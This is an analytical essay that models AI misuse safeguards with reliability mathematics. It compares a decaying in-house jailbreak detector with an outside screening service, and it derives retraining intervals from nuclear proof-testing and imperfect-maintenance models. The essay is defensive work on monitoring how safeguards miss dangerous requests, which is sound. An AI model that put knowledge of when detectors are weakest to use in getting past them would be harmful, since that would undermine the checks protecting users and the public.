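Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays*, jointly estimate the hazard of an event and the hazard of its being reported. In their model, a unit with no report has either had no event or had one that nobody has reported yet. Joint estimation can fail when the observation period is short, because the data may not distinguish rare events from slow reporting. In that case, they take some estimates, such as those for the reporting delay, from an older group with complete follow-up. An AI company could do the same with an earlier product,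 provided it discovers incidents no faster now than it did then.

Missed requests may also take longer to find than leaks. A customer may complain about a leak, but a person who obtained dangerous help has no reason to report it, and the detector raised no alarm. A comparison of recorded incidents would then understate the rising hazard relative to the constant one, even if the company corrected both counts for the same average delay.

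Better reporting can make a constant hazard appear to rise. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was currently at their discretion. If companies now disclosed 30% of incidents and the law raised this to 90%, the public count would triple even if the hazard stayed the same.

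The same discretion makes public databases of AI incidents a weak basis for estimating rates. A database compiled from public reports could not have included the Medicare breach before late September, and it omits incidents that companies found and did not disclose. If two databases collected incidents independently, their overlap would indicate how many both had missed. For example, lists of 40 and 30 incidents with 12 in common would imply 40 × 30/12 = 100 incidents in total, 42 of them on neither list. But databases that rely on the same news coverage overlap more than independent ones would. With 24 incidents in common, the estimate would be only 50, and both databases would look far more complete than they are.

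Serious events are too rare for a company to rely on reading a random sample of conversations, even though this would treat every month alike. Someone who read 500 of the 10,000 conversations each month would find a missed request about once in 30 years, even at the month-nine hazard. An automated search of all the logs is more practical. Whenever the company improves the search, it should run the new version on the old logs as well, so that later months don't look worse merely because it searched them more thoroughly.

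## Committing, switching or renewing the safeguard

So far the company has carried both risks at once. Now suppose it can choose one. It can screen requests with its own detector, which is trained once and so carries the rising hazard, or pay for an outside screening service. The vendor keeps the service up to date, and we assume the service stops every dangerous request. But all conversations then pass through the vendor's software, which has a constant leak hazard of 0.02 a month. Which option is safer depends on how long the company will need screening and whether it can switch later.

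### Fixed contracts and free switching

If the company has to pick one option for a whole period L, the detector is safer when L is shorter than the cumulative crossover T*, and the service is safer when L is longer. On the linear curve, T* is 6.1 months, so the detector suits a three-month pilot and the service suits a one-year contract.

If the company can switch at any time for free, it should always use whichever option currently has the lower hazard, because it can't change the risk it has already run. It should therefore start with the detector and switch to the service at the hazard crossover t_h, after 3.1 months.

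| Plan for 12 months, linear curve | Cumulative hazard | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| Service throughout | 0.24 | 21% |
| Detector throughout | 0.45 | 36% |
| Detector, then service from month 3.1 | 0.21 | 19% |
| Detector, then service from month 6.1 | 0.24 | 21% |

A company that waits until T* to switch from the detector to the service ends up with the same risk as if it had used the service from the start, because the detector's early advantage is gone by then.

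The order matters too. If the company used the service first and the detector for the last 3.1 months, the cumulative hazard would be 0.37. The detector becomes less effective even while it is unused, because people keep inventing new wordings.

A company that can switch freely also needs to know less in advance. Before signing a nine-month contract, a company has to forecast how the detector will decay, because the shape of the curve determines whether T* comes before or after month nine. With free switching, it only has to test the detector regularly with seeded attempts and switch when the miss rate reaches 2%, where the two hazards are equal. Such tests are noisy, but switching a month too early or too late adds only 0.003 to the cumulative hazard on the linear curve.

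### What a switching cost changes

Suppose that moving to the service carries a one-off risk, perhaps because engineers have to copy old conversations across. We can write this as an extra cumulative hazard K. If the company switches at time s, its total over the period is

H(s) + K + λ(L − s)

K is the same whenever the switch happens, so the best date is still t_h, and K affects only whether to switch at all. On the linear curve, switching at t_h lowers the cumulative hazard by c(L − t_h)²/2 compared with keeping the detector until the end. If K is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of an event, this reduction exceeds K only if the assistant will run for more than 7.2 months. A company that plans to shut it down after six months should keep the detector, even though the detector has the higher hazard for the last three.

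The cost delays the move if waiting might avoid it altogether. Suppose nobody knows when the assistant will close, and the chance of closure is δ a month. Each month of waiting then has a chance δ of saving K, so the company should hold on until the detector's hazard exceeds the service's by that amount:

h(s) = λ + δK

With an average remaining life of 12 months and K = 0.05, the best date shifts from 3.1 to 3.8 months. Short planning horizons delay the move further. A company that always looked only three months ahead would not consider it worthwhile until month 4.4.

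Switching can also take time. If connecting the service takes two months of engineering work, the company has to start at month 1.1, while the detector's hazard is still less than half the service's, to be ready when the two hazards cross.

### Uncertain lifetimes and discounting

A company that must commit may not know how long its commitment will last. Suppose the assistant's lifetime is exponentially distributed with mean m, which means that the chance of closure is the same every month. The chance of still being in service at time t is exp(−t/m), so the expected number of missed requests on the linear curve is

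∫₀^∞ (a + ct) exp(−t/m) dt = am + cm²

The expected number of leaks is λm. Missed requests are therefore more numerous if and only if a + cm exceeds λ, which is the same as

m > (λ − a)/c = t_h

If an assistant's lifetime is known, the break-even lifetime is T*, which is twice t_h. If the lifetime is exponentially distributed, the break-even mean is only t_h, because a few assistants last far longer than average and run their extra months when the detector is at its worst.

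Even when the mean lifetime is the same, variation in how long assistants run can change which safeguard is safer. If every assistant runs for exactly four months, there are 0.055 events on average with the detector and 0.08 with the service, so the detector is safer. If lifetimes are exponentially distributed with a mean of four months, the average is still 0.08 with the service but rises to 0.10 with the detector, so the service is safer.

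Real lifetimes probably vary less than an exponential distribution implies, since few companies close a product within a week of launching it. For any distribution, the break-even mean on the linear curve is 2·t_h/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If v is 0.5, the break-even mean is 4.9 months.

These formulas count every event, including repeats. If we instead compare the chance of at least one event, the break-even mean under an exponential lifetime is about 3.4 months rather than 3.1, because the long-lived assistants each have several missed requests.

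Discounting later harm at a rate r gives harm at time t a weight of exp(−rt), the same weight it would have if the assistant had an exponential lifetime with mean 1/r. Over an unlimited period, the rising source is therefore worse if and only if 1/r is longer than t_h. At 5% a year, 1/r is about 20 years, so ordinary discount rates hardly affect a comparison in which the hazards cross after three months. If the lifetime is also uncertain, the two rates add, and discounting at 5% a year reduces a mean lifetime of four months to an effective 3.9 months.

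### Unequal and irreversible harm

We have assumed that a leak and a missed request are equally bad. If one missed request does as much harm as S leaks, the expected harm per month, measured in leaks, is S·h(t) for the detector and λ for the service. This is equivalent to dividing the leak's hazard by S in the earlier comparison. If a missed request is twice as bad as a leak, T* on the linear curve falls from 6.1 to 2.7 months, and if it is half as bad, T* rises to 12.9 months. If it is ten times as bad, the service is the better choice from the first day. Nobody can measure this ratio precisely, and changing it by a factor of two moves the dates as much as changing the demand rate by a factor of two.

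Rescaling works if events can recur and each does its own harm. It goes wrong if the event can happen only once, for instance because it closes the assistant for good. The harm then depends on the chance that the event happens at all, and the hazard in a given month counts only if the assistant has survived until then:

expected harm = S · ∫₀ᴸ h(t) exp(−H(t)) dt = S · (1 − exp(−H(L)))

Over two years, the cumulative hazard is 1.74 with the detector and 0.48 with the service. If a leak is three times as bad as a missed request, the service's hazard is rescaled to 1.44, which is still lower than the detector's. But if either event is final, the chance of a missed request with the detector is 83% and the chance of a leak with the service is 38%. Three times 38% is 114%, so the expected harm is lower with the detector. The rescaled hazards overstate the detector's harm because they include second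 and third missed requests, which can't occur if the first is final.

The timing of an irreversible event can also matter. A closure in month two of a planned year loses ten months of service, while a closure in month eleven loses one. Over 12 months, the detector is 1.7 times as likely as the service to cause a closure, but its expected loss is only 1.2 times as many months, because missed requests tend to come late. The expected months lost are equal for the two options at a horizon of about 9.4 months, roughly three times t_h. A company mainly worried about losing its product early should therefore be willing to tolerate the detector for longer than T*.

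### How often to renew

The company has another option, which is to keep the detector and retrain it. Assume for now that retraining restores it completely, so that its hazard follows the same curve again from the beginning. If the company retrains at intervals of τ, each cycle adds H(τ) to the cumulative hazard, and the long-run average hazard is H(τ)/τ. This is no higher than the constant source's hazard if

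H(τ) ≤ λτ

The rising source has the lower cumulative hazard before T* and the higher one after it, so the condition holds if and only if τ ≤ T*. The longest time the company can commit to an ageing detector, T*, is therefore also the longest it can leave the detector between renewals.

The result also holds over short periods. If τ is at most T*, the detector has accumulated no more hazard than the service at every point within a cycle, so its cumulative hazard since launch never exceeds the service's.

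| Full retraining every | Average hazard, per month | Highest hazard, per month | Chance of a missed request in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.005 | 0.008 | 6% |
| 3 months | 0.011 | 0.020 | 12% |
| 6 months | 0.020 | 0.037 | 21% |
| 12 months | 0.037 | 0.073 | 36% |

The table uses the linear curve. On the exponential curve, the longest acceptable interval is 9.8 months.

A limit on the average allows the hazard to exceed 0.02 late in each cycle. With six-monthly retraining, the hazard reaches nearly 0.04 just before each renewal. If a regulator or customer requires that the hazard never exceed λ, the company has to renew at least every t_h, which is about three months here.

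Retraining also takes time. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of systems such as online fraud detectors, points out that the old model keeps making predictions after the decision to retrain, until its successor takes over. By then the successor's training data are out of date. If the delay is d months, each new detector starts at an effective age of d, and the longest acceptable interval on the linear curve falls to T* − 2d. A one-month delay shortens it from 6.1 to 4.1 months. If the delay is longer than t_h, no schedule is acceptable, because every new detector goes live with a higher hazard than the service.

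### The average failure probability of a tested device

Engineers who design emergency valves and shutdown systems use a similar calculation. Such a device may sit idle for years and fail unnoticed, so operators test it at regular intervals and repair it if necessary. The rate of dangerous failures that only a test or a real emergency would reveal is called λ_DU, for "dangerous undetected".

If the device worked at its last test, the chance that it has failed within the following time t is 1 − exp(−λ_DU·t), or about λ_DU·t while this is small. The chance climbs almost in a straight line from zero to λ_DU·τ just before the next test. The test reveals any failure, repair follows, and the chance drops back to zero. On a graph this looks like the teeth of a saw. The average height of a tooth is half its peak, so the average probability of failure on demand is about

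λ_DU·τ/2

Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the example of a device that has two undetected failures per million hours and is tested yearly. The chance that it has failed peaks at 1.75% and averages 0.88%. On average, about 56 years would pass before a test found a failure.

*PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that the same average also follows from multiplying the failure rate by the average time that a failure lasts. A failure happens on average halfway between tests, so it lasts τ/2 on average before a test finds it, plus any repair time. The first set of slides gives the example of a valve in an undersea well that fails at a rate of eight per million hours, is tested every six months and waits a month for a repair vessel. The hidden failures give an average probability of 1.75%, and the wait for repairs adds 0.58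 percentage points if the well keeps producing in the meantime.

Multiplying the average failure probability by the demand rate gives an average hazard of μ·λ_DU·τ/2. This stays at or below λ if τ is at most 2λ/(μ·λ_DU). That bound is the formula for the linear T* with a = 0 and c = μ·λ_DU, so the engineers' rule is a special case of the renewal result.

But it applies only if demands are rare. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate times the test interval should be far below one. Otherwise a real emergency will usually expose the failure before a test does. In the running example, with one attempt a month and a six-month interval, the product is six. The renewal result still holds because the detector loses effectiveness gradually and each miss is independent of the others. For a detector that broke all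 at once, the formula would overstate the chance of at least one missed request.

### When renewal restores only part of the loss

Lundteigen and Rausand state that the long-run average is valid only if each test returns the device to an "as good as new" condition. Retraining may not do this for a detector, which might learn the common new wordings and still miss a few rare kinds of attack that nobody has labelled.

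Suppose the company retrains every month, and each retraining removes 90% of the decay since the last one. The remaining 10% accumulates, so after 20 months a freshly retrained detector misses as many requests as one that is two months old. The average effective age over the first N months is about 0.05N + 0.45 months. The cumulative hazards are equal when this average reaches t_h, or 3.06 months, which happens when N is about 52. Monthly retraining therefore postpones T* from 6 months to more than four years.

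Retraining spreads the hazard crossover over several months. From about month 22, the hazard rises above 0.02 at the end of each month and falls back below it after retraining. From month 31, the hazard is above 0.02 even immediately after retraining.

More frequent retraining helps very little at this point. HSE gives a worked example with a valve that has dangerous failures at a rate of 0.016 a year. The plant closes once every four years for a full test, which gives an average failure probability of 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. A partial test can find failures that make up 0.009 of the yearly rate, and the operator can run it every three months without closing the plant:

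0.009 × 0.25/2 + 0.007 × 4/2 = 0.001 + 0.014 = 0.015

The quarterly test cuts the probability by more than half. But testing every hour could never bring it below 0.014, because the remaining failures still wait four years for discovery. (HSE's figures are illustrative.)

The same arithmetic applies to the detector if we treat the 10% of decay that retraining never removes as the untested part. Retraining continuously instead of monthly would move T* only from 52 months to 61. Removing 95% of the decay each month instead of 90% would move it to 103 months, and removing 80% would move it to 27.

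This analysis depends on the assumption that the decay left after maintenance accumulates. *A general approach to optimal imperfect maintenance activities of a repairable equipment* (Mullor, Mulero and Trottini, 2024) compares two models of partial maintenance. The calculation above uses "proportional age reduction", in which maintenance removes a share of the age gained since the last maintenance. In "proportional age setback", maintenance removes a share of all the accumulated age, including what earlier maintenance left behind.

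Under age setback, the detector's effective age levels off. If each monthly retraining removes 90% of the accumulated age, the effective age never exceeds 1.1 months, the hazard stays below 0.009, and the two risks never cross. Removing only 28% each month would still keep the long-run average hazard below 0.02. Whether each retraining can fix misses left over from earlier ones therefore matters more than the share it fixes.

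Mullor and colleagues fitted both models to ten years of records from eight safety valves at a nuclear plant. Age setback was the slightly better fit for the valves' actuators and age reduction for the valve bodies, each by less than one point on a standard score of fit. The estimated effectiveness of maintenance on the valve bodies ranged from 33% to 76% depending on the model, so it remained largely uncertain even with a decade of records.

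Nine months of detector data would hardly distinguish age reduction from age setback either. With monthly retraining that removes 90%, age reduction predicts about four misses among 390 jailbreaks in the ninth month, and age setback about two. Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining showed no visible build-up over that time, but a slow one could have gone unnoticed.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a case in which retraining did not stop fraud detectors from getting worse. Researchers tested the detectors on four successive periods and scored them with F1, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Retrained models did better than an unchanged one throughout, but their best F1 score still fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Without retraining, the best score fell from 0.27 to 0.20.

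These are falls of about a quarter in both cases, so retraining raised performance without slowing its decline. The decline may have happened because the later periods were harder, rather than because the models were old, and in that case no renewal schedule could have restored the original performance. The model trained on the third period had the best F1 score in both the first and last periods, which is odd if performance depended on recent training data. Fraud also became rarer, which by itself lowers F1.

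### The nuclear age-reduction model

Vrbanic, Szikszai and Basic (2014), in *Incorporating Ageing Effects into PSA Applications*, used age reduction to project the risk at a Canadian-designed nuclear plant over 20 years. In their model a component of calendar age t, last maintained at time x, has an effective age of

t − ρx

The factor ρ is 1 if maintenance makes the component as good as new and 0 if it does nothing. The failure rate grows linearly with effective age, and its graph is a saw-tooth in which each tooth starts a little higher than the last.

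For the air-handling units, the benefit of maintenance depends heavily on ρ. Their failure rate grows by 15% of its initial value for every year of effective age. Over 20 years, it would quadruple without maintenance but rise by only 15% with maintenance every two years and ρ = 0.95.

Vrbanic and colleagues assigned ρ by judgement. They used 0.9 or 0.95 for equipment that staff regularly service, 0.5 or 0.75 for most cables and pipes, and zero for foundations, which they assumed nobody inspects. Using lower values, such as 0.7 to 0.8 instead of 0.95, raised the projected frequency of severe core damage after 20 years about tenfold. They regard their results as only indicative and think accurate long-term projections are generally impossible.

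An AI company that assumed 95% renewal and got 75% would make the same kind of error. With monthly retraining, T* would come after 21 months instead of 103. The company could check its assumption by testing each retrained detector on both new attacks and old ones that earlier versions missed.

No kind of renewal reduces a constant hazard. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) notes that reducing a component's effective age does not affect its failures if the hazard does not depend on age. For example, reinstalling the same leaky software every month would leave the leak hazard at 0.02.

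### Renewals that cause harm

Maintenance can itself cause accidents. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, divide the risk connected with a safety test into the part that the test detects and the part that it causes. They consider a test worthwhile only if it detects more risk than it causes. They list four ways in which tests at nuclear plants cause risk:

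- The test may trigger an emergency shutdown.
- It may wear out the equipment.
- Staff may leave a component in the wrong state afterwards.
- The component may be unavailable while the test is running.

Retraining a detector carries similar risks. A new version could crash the assistant, or an engineer could set its blocking threshold wrongly. Screening might stop for an hour during the changeover. Retraining a detector on its own labels is the closest equivalent to wear. In Piet and colleagues' test, this made performance worse when the first version was weak.

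Suppose each retraining adds a one-off cumulative hazard K and otherwise restores the detector fully. On the linear curve, the average hazard is

a + cτ/2 + K/τ

Longer intervals raise the second term and lower the third. The total is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best interval:

τ = √(2K/c)

If each retraining carries about a 1% chance of an event (K = 0.01), the best interval is 1.8 months, which gives an average hazard of 0.013. Weekly retraining would give 0.046, which is worse than leaving the detector alone for a year. Retraining as often as possible is therefore sound advice only if each retraining is very safe.

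An interval somewhat longer than the best one adds little risk. With quarterly retraining, the average hazard is 0.014, about a tenth above the minimum. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a similar result for the steam isolation valves at one plant. The interval with the lowest risk was about two months, and slightly longer intervals added little risk. This was consistent with the three months experts had recommended on qualitative grounds.

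If K is above 0.0275, the company should use the outside service instead. With the best retraining interval, the average hazard is a + √(2Kc), which reaches 0.02 at that value of K. The threshold equals the lead that the constant source builds up by t_h, and the best interval there is t_h itself. So on the linear curve, if the company retrains less often than every three months because each retraining is risky, it would be safer with the service.

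### Replacing the model and keeping the detector

A company may replace the model behind its assistant several times while the detector stays in place. The hazard from missed requests depends on the detector's age, so launching a new model does not reset it. On the linear curve, if the company changes the model after six months but keeps the old detector, the chance of a missed request within the year is still 36%. Fully retraining the detector at the same time lowers that chance to 21%.

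Short model lifetimes therefore shorten the period L only if the safeguard is retired with the model. If the same detector is kept for a second six-month model, it is between six and twelve months old during that period, and its cumulative hazard is 0.33, compared with 0.12 for the service. An assessor who looked at each model separately would miss the detector's age and conclude that it was acceptable in both periods, because each is just below T*.

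The new model may also change the demands on the old safeguard. If it is more capable and attracts twice as many dangerous requests from month six, the chance that the safeguard misses one within the year rises from 36% to 54%. OpenAI had a related problem when its existing checks proved inadequate for its long-running model.

The company also cannot assume that a new detector's miss rate will change over time as the old one's did. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that changed software is a new item, because a change of design is not a repair in the usual engineering sense. A replacement valve of the same type has a known failure rate on its first day, but nobody has yet measured the miss rate of a retrained or redesigned detector, which may also decay at a different speed. The renewal interval of 6.1 months is only a starting estimate for the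 next version, and the company needs at least two rounds of seeded tests, some months apart, to replace it with its own estimate.
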